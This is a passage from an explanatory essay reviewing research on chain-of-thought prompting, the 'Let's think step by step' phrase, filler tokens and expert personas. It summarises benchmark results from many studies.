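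Part of that loss arises because the test is multiple choice and more than one option can be defensible. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be found, with "child's room", "boy's bedroom", "own home", "toy store" and "house" as the options. Without the phrase, text-davinci-002 chose "child's room", the answer marked correct. With the phrase, it reasoned that a child's room is likely to be in a house and chose "house", which was marked wrong. Kojima and colleagues say that much of the reasoning on these questions was sensible even when the final choice was wrong, but users still got fewer right answers with the phrase.

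On arithmetic problems, a model could also keep calculating after reaching the correct answer. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at a fair for 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel. The model must find how much he spent on the ride. With the phrase, text-davinci-002 correctly worked out that he used 9 tickets, worth 81 dollars. It then subtracted 81 from the 117 dollars he had paid for all his tickets and answered 36.

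Kojima and colleagues read 50 MultiArith solutions with correct final answers and found sound reasoning in 94% of them.

### Sixteen sentences

Kojima and colleagues also tried fifteen other openings on MultiArith in place of "Let's think step by step", again with text-davinci-002.

| Opening of the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
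| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | 70.8 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | 55.7 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
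| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | 16.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |
| (No opening, immediate answer) | 17.7 |

Reynolds and McDonell's sentence, which they had suggested without testing, scored 72.2%. The suggestion was a good one, though the test used a later model with more training than the GPT-3 they had in mind.

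The irrelevant sentences work as a control, which the "TL;DR:" experiment lacked. Each of them also gave the model a chance to write something before the second prompt asked for the answer, and the scores stayed between 13.1% and 17.5%, slightly below the immediate answer. An interruption is not enough, then, and neither is the mere opportunity to write more. The words have to lead to working. (Kojima and colleagues ran the misleading and irrelevant sentences a few months after the others, through OpenAI's online service, so the conditions may have differed slightly.)

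With 600 problems, chance alone can shift a score near 78% by about 3 points either way, so "Let's think step by step" and "First," are practically tied. "Let's think step by step" was also the best of sixteen prompts on this test, and picking the top scorer tends to inflate its score. It also worked well on other sets of problems, but nothing in the table suggests that its exact wording is special.

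### The gain by model

The headline numbers all come from text-davinci-002. An appendix to the paper has quite different results for other models. All the scores below are for MultiArith, and each set of examples has eight.

| Model | Training | Immediate answer | With phrase | Plain examples | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Base | 3.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
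| text-davinci-001 | Instruction-tuned | 8.0 | 47.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction-tuned | 17.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 93.0 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | Base | 25.5 | 66.1 | – | – |
| text-curie-001 | Instruction-tuned | 4.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| T0, 11 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned | 2.8 | 3.2 | – | – |
| OPT, 13 billion parameters | Base | 3.7 | 2.2 | – | – |

In the original GPT-3, the subject of the early advice, the phrase raised accuracy from 3.3% to 19.0%, so the model still got about four out of five problems wrong. Smaller models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J gained nothing, staying below 4% with or without the phrase. On GSM8K, the phrase raised accuracy from 2.1% to 2.4% in the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, from 7.0% to 10.5% in the 62-billion-parameter version, and from 12.5% to 43.0% in the full-sized one.

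So size matters a great deal, and a small model doesn't benefit even with instruction tuning. This is unsurprising if the model can't carry out the steps reliably. *NN Inner Monologue* illustrates this with a calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the answer, it solves an *n*-step problem with probability *p*ⁿ. With five steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about 95% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds about 59% of the time, and at 50% per step about 3%.

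### A request or the start of a document?

The original GPT-3 scored 44.3% when given examples with reasoning, so it could do much more of this arithmetic than it did with the phrase. In text-davinci-001, the score with the phrase more than doubled to 47.8%, while the score with examples fell to 36.8%.

This pattern fits poorly with the view that the phrase works as a cue about documents. If it did, a model trained only on documents should already respond well to it, and training the model to follow requests should not much change how the phrase compares with examples. The pattern makes more sense if text-davinci-001 had learned to treat the phrase as an instruction.

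PaLM is the best evidence on the other side. Google trained it only to predict text, and the phrase raised its MultiArith score from 25.5% to 66.1%, a slightly larger gain than text-davinci-001's. *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) had reported about 95% for PaLM on MultiArith with examples that included reasoning, so the phrase alone produced about 60% of the gain from examples. The same calculation gives about 80% for text-davinci-002, which was instruction-tuned, and about 40% for the original GPT-3, another base model. These comparisons are rough, because PaLM's score with examples comes from a different study and PaLM could write up to 256 tokens, while the others were limited to 128.

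The prompt "First," also counts against the instruction account, because it contains no instruction. It is only a plausible first word for an answer that goes through steps in order, yet it worked almost as well as "Let's think step by step," even in an instruction-tuned model.

Knowing how the models were trained should help settle this, but little of that information was public, which Kojima and colleagues list as a limitation. They argue that OpenAI's published description of its instruction-tuning data shows no special effort to teach multi-step reasoning. *NN Inner Monologue*, however, gives OpenAI's instruction-tuned line as an example of a model that acquired the habit through further training. Both can be right, because people who write sample answers to math questions may show their working without being told to.

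The rise from 47.8% with text-davinci-001 to 78.7% with text-davinci-002 is even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Model index for researchers* lists the later model as a tuned version of code-davinci-002, a base model trained on text and code. The improvement may therefore come as much from a better base model as from instruction tuning.

I think "Let's think step by step" can work as a document cue in a capable enough base model, and that instruction tuning made it work much better in a model that wasn't capable enough. The evidence for the first claim comes mainly from PaLM, and the evidence for the second comes from a single pair of OpenAI models. Neither claim explains why writing the steps improves the answer, which is a separate question about human text and extra computation.

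### What is left of the gain

By 2023, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, developers routinely trained models on text that included step-by-step reasoning. "Let's think step by step" helps less when a model already reasons this way without being asked.

Later work also found that chain of thought helps mainly on symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic, so Kojima and colleagues' weak results on common sense were evidently not specific to one model or pair of tests. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, pooled results from more than 100 papers and ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. In the pooled results, chain of thought added about 14 points on symbolic tasks, 12 on mathematics and 7 on logic, but less than a point on average on everything else. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, as much as 95% of the gain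 came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, is the most direct test of the phrase itself on newer models. It compared asking models to think step by step with asking them to answer directly. Each model answered the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times per condition.

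Among models not specially trained to reason, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most, a little over 10 points each. GPT-4o mini gained about 4, which could have been due to chance. Adding "Let's think step by step" also made answers more variable, so models sometimes failed questions they otherwise got right. Among reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 3.

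Even these gains are measured against a model told not to explain itself, much as the 2022 gains were measured against a model that had to answer at once. Many of the models wrote out steps without being told to or not to, and the request helped those models little. With the request, the reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer to reply, and some of the others took several times as long. The newest models in the report date from spring 2025, so its exact figures are already out of date.

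## Does the step-by-step phrase work through human text or through extra computation?

There are at least three explanations for why a model answers math problems better when "Let's think step by step" gets it to write out its working.

One explanation is that the step-by-step phrase is associated with careful writers, who are right more often than careless ones. On this view, the steps are only a sign of quality and don't themselves improve the answer.

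Another explanation is that reasoning in small steps could let a model reach an unfamiliar answer, because each step appears many times in the training text. Few documents give the answer to a new word problem, but many state that 9 times 9 is 81.

The last explanation is that the extra length helps, whatever the words are. A model does a fixed amount of calculation per token, so a longer reply gives it more calculation before it answers.

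These explanations predict different results in three cases that researchers can test. In the first, *filler* (meaningless tokens such as a row of dots) replaces the written reasoning. In the second, the reasoning is wrong or irrelevant. In the third, no training document contains both the question and its answer, but documents do connect each step to the next.

| Test | Careful authors | Familiar steps | Extra computation |
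|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | No gain | No gain | Gain |
| Wrong steps | Gain, if they look careful | The error carries into the answer | Gain |
| Irrelevant steps | Gain, if they look careful | No gain | Gain |
| Question and answer never in the same document | No special gain | Large gain | Gain depends only on how much calculation is needed |

### Dots, equations and late reasoning

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran the first of these tests in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. (Wei is Jason Wei, not the Jerry Wei of the reversed-label experiments.) They used worked examples rather than the phrase, and varied what the examples showed between the question and the answer. The model copied the format of the examples. The table gives accuracy in percent for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. MAWPS is a collection of easier word problems,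 and the last two columns are short versions of the letter and coin tasks.

| What the examples showed | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |

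Dots didn't help, which counts against the extra-computation explanation. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, which is a problem for the careful-author explanation, because those prompts contained the same careful writing. A defender could reply that someone who answers first and explains later is a different sort of author. But style in general seems to matter little. Three people wrote separate sets of reasoning for the examples, and one of them also wrote a deliberately terse set. GSM8K scores with these four sets ranged from 11.1% to 17.6%, all well above the 6.5% for answers alone.

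Equations helped on the easier problems but not on GSM8K. In one GSM8K-style problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. Limited to an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points. LaMDA also got the arithmetic wrong, since the left side equals 9, coincidentally the right answer. With full reasoning, it first worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second period and then added the 4 from the first.

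The test with dots probably gave the model much less extra computation than a few sentences of reasoning would have, because the number of dots matched the number of characters in the equation. To allow more computation, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant with rows of ellipses, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains of thought it had written for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight multiple-choice tests, and it fell slightly on some.

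### Training a model on overlapping fragments

Prystawski, Li and Goodman tested the familiar-steps explanation in *Why think step by step?* (2023). They note that a document usually keeps to a few closely related topics. An encyclopaedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but neither is likely to mention "the climate of France's capital". A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use what it learned from both pages.

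Prystawski and colleagues generated their own training data so they could control which variables appeared together. They built networks of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, in which some variables influenced others, and wrote out samples as lines such as "X42=1". Each sample included only one variable and those within a few links of it, with about a fifth removed at random. In each network, they also chose 25 pairs of variables that strongly predicted each other without a direct link, and kept both members of a pair from appearing in the same sample. They trained a small Transformer from scratch on a million samples from each of ten networks.

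The test gave the model one member of a held-out pair and asked for the probability of the other. The model either answered immediately or first filled in some other variables:

- When it filled in the variables that connected the two, its error fell significantly.
- When it chose for itself which variables to fill in, it did about as well.
- When it filled in the same number of irrelevant variables, it did about as well as answering immediately.

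The irrelevant variables gave the model just as many tokens to compute with, so extra computation can't explain the gain here.

Prystawski and colleagues then removed the local structure in two ways. In one version, each sample showed nearly every variable, but never both members of a held-out pair. Intermediate variables gave no substantial advantage. In the other, they took the neighborhoods from a different network, so variables that appeared together were usually only weakly related. Intermediate variables didn't help there either, because the model had no reliable relationships to chain together. Its estimates stayed close to how often each variable was 1 overall.

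Steps were also unnecessary for strongly related pairs that the local samples did show together. The model's immediate answers for those were nearly perfect.

Prystawski and colleagues published their theory after the step-by-step phrase was famous, so they didn't predict its success. But they derived the theory from a fact about text, and either control could have contradicted it.

### A chain of three variables

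Suppose A influences B, and B influences C. Each is 0 or 1, and each matches the one before it 90% of the time. The training text shows A with B and B with C, but never A with C. If A is 1, the true probability that C is 1 is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The first term covers the case where both links match, and the second the case where both fail.

A model that has never seen A with C has no evidence about how they are related. In Prystawski and colleagues' proof, it answers 0.5, a pure guess. Their proof also assumes that the model learns the links it has seen imperfectly, as a blend of the truth and a guess. Say the blend is 80% truth. The model then believes that B matches A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the same for C and B. If it writes down a value for B before predicting C, the probability that it ends with C = 1 is

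0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.70

The error falls from 0.32 to about 0.12, even though the model has learned nothing new about A and C. In general, for chains like this one,

estimate with steps = *w* × truth + (1 − *w*) × guess

where *w* is the product of the weights on the truth at each link, here 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Since *w* is always above zero, steps always reduce this error. They reduce it less in longer chains, and with ten links of this quality *w* is only about 0.11.

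*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that language models fine-tuned on invented facts completely failed to combine two of them unless they wrote out the intermediate step. When the two facts appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt, models could combine them without writing out that step.

### When dots do help

The failures with dots didn't show whether a Transformer is unable to use filler tokens or just hadn't learned to. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that it can learn to use them.

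Researchers trained a Transformer with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to determine whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The strings 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. With twelve strings of three digits, accuracy was 66%, close to chance, when the model answered immediately, and 100% when dots came before the answer.

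The dots worked because the puzzle splits into many small checks that don't depend on each other. The model can use each dot to add up a different pair of strings and look for a third that completes it. Then it only has to determine whether any check succeeded.

In a word problem, by contrast, each step usually needs the result of the one before. A Transformer passes information through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can read only from the layers below it, at the same token or earlier ones. Extra dots let the model do more calculations in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many it can do in sequence. Written steps allow a longer sequence because when the model writes "81", that result becomes input to the first layer, and the next calculation can start from it.

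Pfau and colleagues state this limit in terms of TC⁰, the class of problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve at a fixed depth. A Transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of dots grows polynomially with the input's length, but a long enough chain of thought can take it outside. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that dots can also be less efficient than written steps on a problem inside TC⁰. To tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, a simplified Transformer needs a number of written steps proportional to the string's length, but a number of dots that grows faster than any polynomial in that length. The coin-flip task is a version of this problem, but it is too short for the theorem to explain why dots failed there.

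Learning to use dots was also hard. Pfau and colleagues got the perfect score by training on a mix of dotted sequences and sequences that wrote out the sums of pairs. On slightly longer lists, a model trained only on dots stayed at about 71%, no better than answering immediately. When each written example instead used steps that depended on earlier ones, as human reasoning usually does, the skill failed to transfer to dots in eight of nine runs. Ordinary human text is therefore poor training for using filler, which may be why LaMDA and the model Lanham and colleagues tested gained nothing from it.

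Newer results are mixed. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1% on questions that involve adding two remembered facts, and counting up to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler before the question didn't help, which fits the computation explanation because a Transformer can't process a question before it appears in the input.

On the other hand, *Think Fast* (2026) tried between 10 and 1,000 filler tokens on frontier models and found practically no effect across its benchmarks, though repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models somewhat. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that filler could beat an immediate answer in a large Qwen model, but couldn't match written steps. Filler can evidently also act as a bad cue. Lists of animals or fruits cut accuracy on multiplication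 from about 90% to almost nothing, because the model rambled instead of giving short answers.

The 3SUM result also shows a limit of the familiar-steps explanation. The model that had to answer immediately failed even though it had trained on ten million puzzles paired with their answers. In Prystawski and colleagues' experiment, seeing two variables together in training was enough for the model to answer without steps. Steps can therefore help either because the training text never connected the question to the answer, or because the connection takes more calculation than the model can do at once.

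### Wrong steps

If the steps carry results forward, a mistake in them should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues inserted one mistaken sentence into a chain of thought and let the model continue from there. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. When the inserted sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and picked a wrong option.

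The effect varied a lot by task. On algebra problems, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points, and the full chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time compared with answering before any reasoning. On easy science questions, which the model could mostly answer without reasoning, it raised accuracy by less than a point and changed the answer less than 10% of the time. A set of logic questions didn't fit this pattern, because the answers depended heavily on the reasoning even though it improved accuracy by only a point.

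*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) points out that a chain of thought often ends by stating the answer, so a model in such a test might just copy the last number it sees. This objection applies to Lanham and colleagues' test, although the model itself wrote that last number after the mistake. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), changing a single intermediate value changed the later steps as well as the final answer, which is some evidence against simple copying. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) examined models' activations during multi-step arithmetic. A simple classifier could read each result from the activations only shortly before the model wrote it, so the model apparently worked out the answer as it wrote rather than beforehand.

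The main evidence on the other side comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025), which trained Transformers from scratch on problems with formal solution steps. Models trained on steps that had nothing to do with the problem did about as well as models trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar types of problem. This is hard to reconcile with the familiar-steps explanation. But those models had practice with irrelevant steps, much as Pfau and colleagues' models had practice with dots, and a model trained on human text has had little practice with either.

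### Step-by-step answers without a prompt

If the phrase works by picking out a kind of document, then a base model should already give that kind of document some probability without it. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, looked for such continuations in Google's PaLM-2 Large. Their prompt was only "Q:", the question and "A:". They tried each of the ten most likely first tokens of the reply, rather than just the top one, and let the model continue from there.

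In one problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. The model's most likely reply was "$60.00", which is wrong. The reply that started from the tenth most likely first token began "We can calculate the price", worked through the discount and reached the right answer, $64.

Wang and Zhou then automatically picked the one of the ten replies whose answer had the largest lead in probability over the next most likely alternative. In a check of 100 questions, 88% of the replies picked this way contained written steps. On GSM8K, the method raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2% with no change to the prompt, while a step-by-step prompt reached 75.1%. On Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, the method beat the prompt, 25.1% to 17.5%. Some of the method's gain must come from having ten attempts to choose from, but a majority vote over ten ordinary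 samples from PaLM-2 Large reached only 40.6%.

So the base model could already write solutions in steps, but it ranked them below short answers. Wang and Zhou suggest this is because most questions in its training text were simple. Under the continuation heuristic, a cue should raise the rank of the longer solutions. Their method became less reliable when a problem needed three or more steps, which they attribute to such solutions being rarer in the training text.

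They also asked whether celebrities were born in an even or odd year. PaLM-2 Large got 57% right by default and 95% with the new method, often by stating the year first. This looks like a natural example of the chain Prystawski and colleagues described, since plenty of text links Nicolas Cage to 1964, but hardly anyone writes that he was born in an even year.

### Past the ceiling of the mixture formula

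In the mixture formula, a cue changes only how much weight the model gives to each type of document. In the three-variable example, no document of any type connects A with C, so the model's immediate answer is 0.5 for every type. Any weighted average of those answers is also 0.5, so no cue about authors could change it. Writing down B raises the answer to 0.70.

Within one type of document, an answer reached through steps follows

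P(answer | question) = Σₛ P(*s* | question) × P(answer | question, *s*)

where *s* is a possible set of written steps. If the model knew all the probabilities perfectly, the right side would equal its immediate answer, and writing steps would gain nothing. Steps help because real models are imperfect, and can often predict several small moves better than one large one.

Facts about human text explain why the phrase leads a model to write out steps, and much of why some steps work better than others. They also explain part of why steps are needed, since documents leave many connections unstated. They don't explain why a model fails at a puzzle after seeing millions of solved cases. That failure comes from the limited calculation the model can do before each token. Both causes probably matter on ordinary math problems, but no experiment here measures how much each contributes. Of the three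 explanations, the idea that the phrase simply makes the model imitate more careful authors has the least support.

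## Does telling a model that it is an expert make it more accurate?

An *expert persona* is a statement in the prompt that the model is an expert, or that the answer comes from one. A typical example is "You are a world-class expert in physics", and several AI companies recommend similar lines.

People who know a subject are right about it more often than people who don't, so text attributed to an expert should be right more often than other text. By the continuation heuristic, a model should therefore be more accurate when the prompt attributes its answer to an expert. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) describe much the same reasoning behind expert personas in *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, and then test it.

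By the same argument, a prompt that introduces the model as a genius may make fiction more likely, and fictional experts say what suits the plot, whether or not it is true. Real experts probably don't often announce that they are world-class, but such claims appear in advertisements and in stories, where the reader has to learn quickly that a character is brilliant.

### The Expert Generator

In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published an early, openly fictional prompt template. Its narrator types a question into an "Expert Generator", a machine that simulates the person best qualified to answer it. The expert can be dead or alive, real or invented. GPT-3 fills in the expert's name, and the narrator then asks that person the question.

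When the question was why the sky is blue, GPT-3 named Carl Sagan, the astronomer and television presenter. In its answer, Sagan correctly explained that gas molecules in the air scatter blue light more than other colors. When the question was the *f*(*f*(3)) problem from the step-by-step examples, GPT-3 named the mathematician John von Neumann, who "stared at me silently". The narrator pointed out that a child could answer the question, but von Neumann kept staring each time the narrator repeated it.

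This response is plausible as fiction, although it doesn't solve the arithmetic problem. Characters in stories stare at each other far more often than they evaluate functions, whereas a popular astronomer explaining the sky is a familiar scene. The silence may also have a more ordinary cause, since GPT-3 tended to get stuck in loops when a prompt looked unlike its training text. GPT-3 had also got the same problem wrong when the prompt didn't involve von Neumann.

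GPT-3 named Elon Musk as the expert for a question about making advanced AI safe. The narrator said he had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. Evidently, a person only needs to be prominent in text about a subject for the model to name them as an expert on it.

Reynolds and McDonell mostly recommended characters as a way to shape the kind of answer a model gives. Naming a figure such as Gandhi or Ayn Rand, for example, conveys a set of attitudes that would otherwise take paragraphs to describe. They also suggested staging a conversation between a teacher and a student. They warned that simply asking GPT-3 to be thorough and point out mistakes may produce a comic dialogue in which it always says the user is wrong. These claims could all be true even if personas never made an answer more accurate.

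### The masterful translator

Reynolds and McDonell tested one expert prompt on French-to-English translation. It gave the French phrase and continued, "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". It contained no worked examples.

On Babbage, the smaller model, this prompt scored 26.5 BLEU, compared with 23.5 for the plain "French:" and "English:" labels. It also beat every ten-example prompt tested on that model. On Curie, the larger model, the master translator prompt scored 32.9, slightly below the plain labels' 33.3.

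Reynolds and McDonell credit the prompt with making a translation the only reasonable continuation, and they say the same of the plain labels. Babbage may have needed only a clearer statement of the task. If "masterful" and "flawlessly" had brought out hidden skill, Curie should have benefited too, because it had more skill to bring out.

No control prompt used the same sentence with an ordinary or clumsy translator, so we can't tell whether the mention of expertise caused the three-point gain on Babbage. This is unfortunate because Babbage and Curie were base models, the kind that the argument from human text describes best.

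### Better than whom?

In the first large test, expert personas appeared to help. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested Vicuna-13B, an instruction-tuned model, on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. After each question they asked, "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" Vicuna scored highest when the persona was an expert in the exact subject, lower with experts in neighboring subjects, and lower still with experts in unrelated fields. This order held in all four broad areas of the exam, but not in subjects where Vicuna was close to guessing, such as high-school macroeconomics.

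The experts also usually beat four neutral personas: a student, an average student, a person and an average person. But Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas* that Salewski and colleagues had no condition without a persona. The physicist persona may have raised Vicuna's score on physics, or it may have left the score unchanged while the historian and the average person lowered it. A user deciding whether to add an expert persona needs to know which happened.

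Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, compared prompts that mention a role with a control that gave only the question. In the revised version, they tested 162 roles, from lawyer and software engineer to mother and stranger, on 2,410 MMLU questions, using nine instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Some prompts told the model who it was ("You are a lawyer"), and others told it who it was talking to.

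None of the 162 roles did significantly better than the control. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy, especially with Llama-3-70B. Two Qwen models were insensitive to every role.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to predict which roles would work. One candidate predictor was perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. A prompt that resembles ordinary writing should have low perplexity and, according to the continuation heuristic, should work better. Across roles, lower perplexity was weakly associated with better performance in two of the model families they tested, but associated with worse performance in the other two.

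Picking the best role for each question after seeing the results would raise accuracy a lot. Zheng and colleagues take this to show that for each question some role can lead to the right answer, though none of their selection methods did much better than picking a role at random. Luck inflates the hindsight figure, because each question has four options and, with 162 attempts, some role will often give the right answer by chance.

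The content of a persona does affect a model's answers, even if it rarely makes them more accurate, so the conclusion that its effect may be largely random probably goes too far. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave 162 personas to seven models and compared them with 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". Answers varied more across the personas than across the rewordings, in every model and on every dataset.

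### Matching the expert to the question

An average over all roles includes mismatches, such as a lawyer answering chemistry questions, so it could hide a benefit from the right role. Zheng and colleagues checked this by comparing roles that matched a question's field with roles that didn't. Matching raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. With that many questions and roles, the difference was statistically significant, but it was too small for a user to notice.

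Basil and colleagues also found no benefit from matching the persona to the subject. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, physics experts answering physics questions did no better than the baseline. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had a persona from an unrelated field, it refused to answer in 10.56 of 25 attempts per question on average, typically stating that it lacked the relevant expertise, even though the persona had not removed any of the model's knowledge.

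The most favorable results for expert personas come from *Principled Personas*. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned open models on 27 tasks with a total of 21,575 questions. Some personas were fixed for a whole task, such as "an expert in biology". For others, a separate model generated an expert persona for each question at three levels of detail, such as an expert in history, in ancient history, or in Minoan civilization.

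Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B with experts described at the middle level of detail, which improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. Gemma-2-27B with the narrowest experts got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Across all the models, the two more specific kinds of custom-written expert significantly improved results, but there was no significant improvement from the broad ones and the fixed ones, which are closest to what most people type.

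The narrow personas may have helped by giving the model a hint rather than by telling it that it was an expert. One persona was an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", the operation that rounds a number up. Another model had generated that persona from the question, so the prompt included the idea the question depends on. Testing a prompt that said only "This question is about the ceiling function" would show how much the claim of expertise adds to the hint.

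The same study found that personas irrelevant to the task can greatly reduce accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told models that their name was Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favorite color was green, and in some cases accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Part of that drop comes from using the worst result among twelve names or six colors for each task, since the worst of several scores tends to be low. But the average effect of these personas was also significantly negative. It is hard to see how patterns in human documents would explain this, since liking green has no obvious connection to a writer's mathematical ability.

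### Personas that know less

Basil and colleagues showed in one experiment that a persona can lower a model's accuracy much more easily than raise it. They tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on GPQA Diamond and on 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times per persona.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved any model. On MMLU-Pro, no expert persona significantly improved five of the six models. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved with all five expert personas, including by 8.9 points with an engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain.

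Basil and colleagues also wrote three personas with little knowledge: a layperson without special training, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and "a 4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese". All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy there. On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and layperson personas lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy. In one case, though, the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on GPQA Diamond by 9.8 points, which Basil and colleagues attribute to a quirk of that model. With dozens of comparisons, a few odd results are likely.

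Other studies also found that models can play someone less informed. Salewski and colleagues had ChatGPT describe 196 types of car without naming them, and a separate program then tried to match the descriptions to photographs. The program was right about 4% of the time when ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% of the time when it wrote as a twenty-year-old. In *Principled Personas*, the largest Llama and Gemma models often did better as the persona's education rose from none to graduate level, although it had little effect on the Qwen models.

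The mixture formula can produce this asymmetry. In the earlier example, careful documents were right 90% of the time and careless ones 40%, and careful documents made up 20% of the mixture. Suppose further training has made careful answers the default by raising their share to 98%. The table compares the effects of the same cues from each starting point. The numbers are invented, as before.

| How likely the cue is in careful documents, compared with careless ones | Accuracy, starting from 20% careful | Accuracy, starting from 98% careful |
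|---|---|---|
| 36 times | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| 6 times | 70.0% | 89.8% |
| No cue | 50.0% | 89.0% |
| One sixth as likely | 42.0% | 84.5% |
| One thirty-sixth as likely | 40.3% | 68.8% |

From the first starting point, an expert cue can add 35 points and an ignorant cue can take away fewer than 10. From the second, an expert cue can add at most 1 point and an ignorant cue can take away 20. An expert cue can therefore add almost nothing when the model already answers as an expert. This fits Basil and colleagues' setup particularly well, because even their baseline used the line "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly."

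So the heuristic predicts the asymmetry, provided that the model's default is already expert. Instruction tuning also predicts it, because a model trained to do what it is told can obey an instruction to be ignorant but not one to know more than it knows. Giving the model the persona of a toddler who believes the moon is made of cheese is close to directly asking for wrong answers. The layperson persona is a fairer test because it only specifies what training the speaker lacks.

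The two accounts predict different results in a base model. If the model's default is a mixture of good and bad writers, the heuristic predicts that expert personas will help a lot and novice personas will hurt only a little, as in the first column of the table. The instruction account predicts little effect in either direction, because a base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Running the same personas on a base model and its instruction-tuned version would test this directly. Salewski, Zheng, Luz de Araujo, Basil and their colleagues all used models with further training, so the controlled results don't test the argument on base models, where it applies best. The translation scores come from base models, but they aren't a good test because they cover only one task and lack the right control.

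### When any persona costs accuracy

Hu, Rostami and Thomason argue in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) that personas make models less accurate on factual questions. They suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts. On MMLU, a persona of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", lowered overall accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and one of about 150 tokens lowered it to 66.3%.

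Their fuller results cover five models, two of which (the R1 models) are reasoning models. The last column below averages over all twelve personas, whether or not they suit the question.

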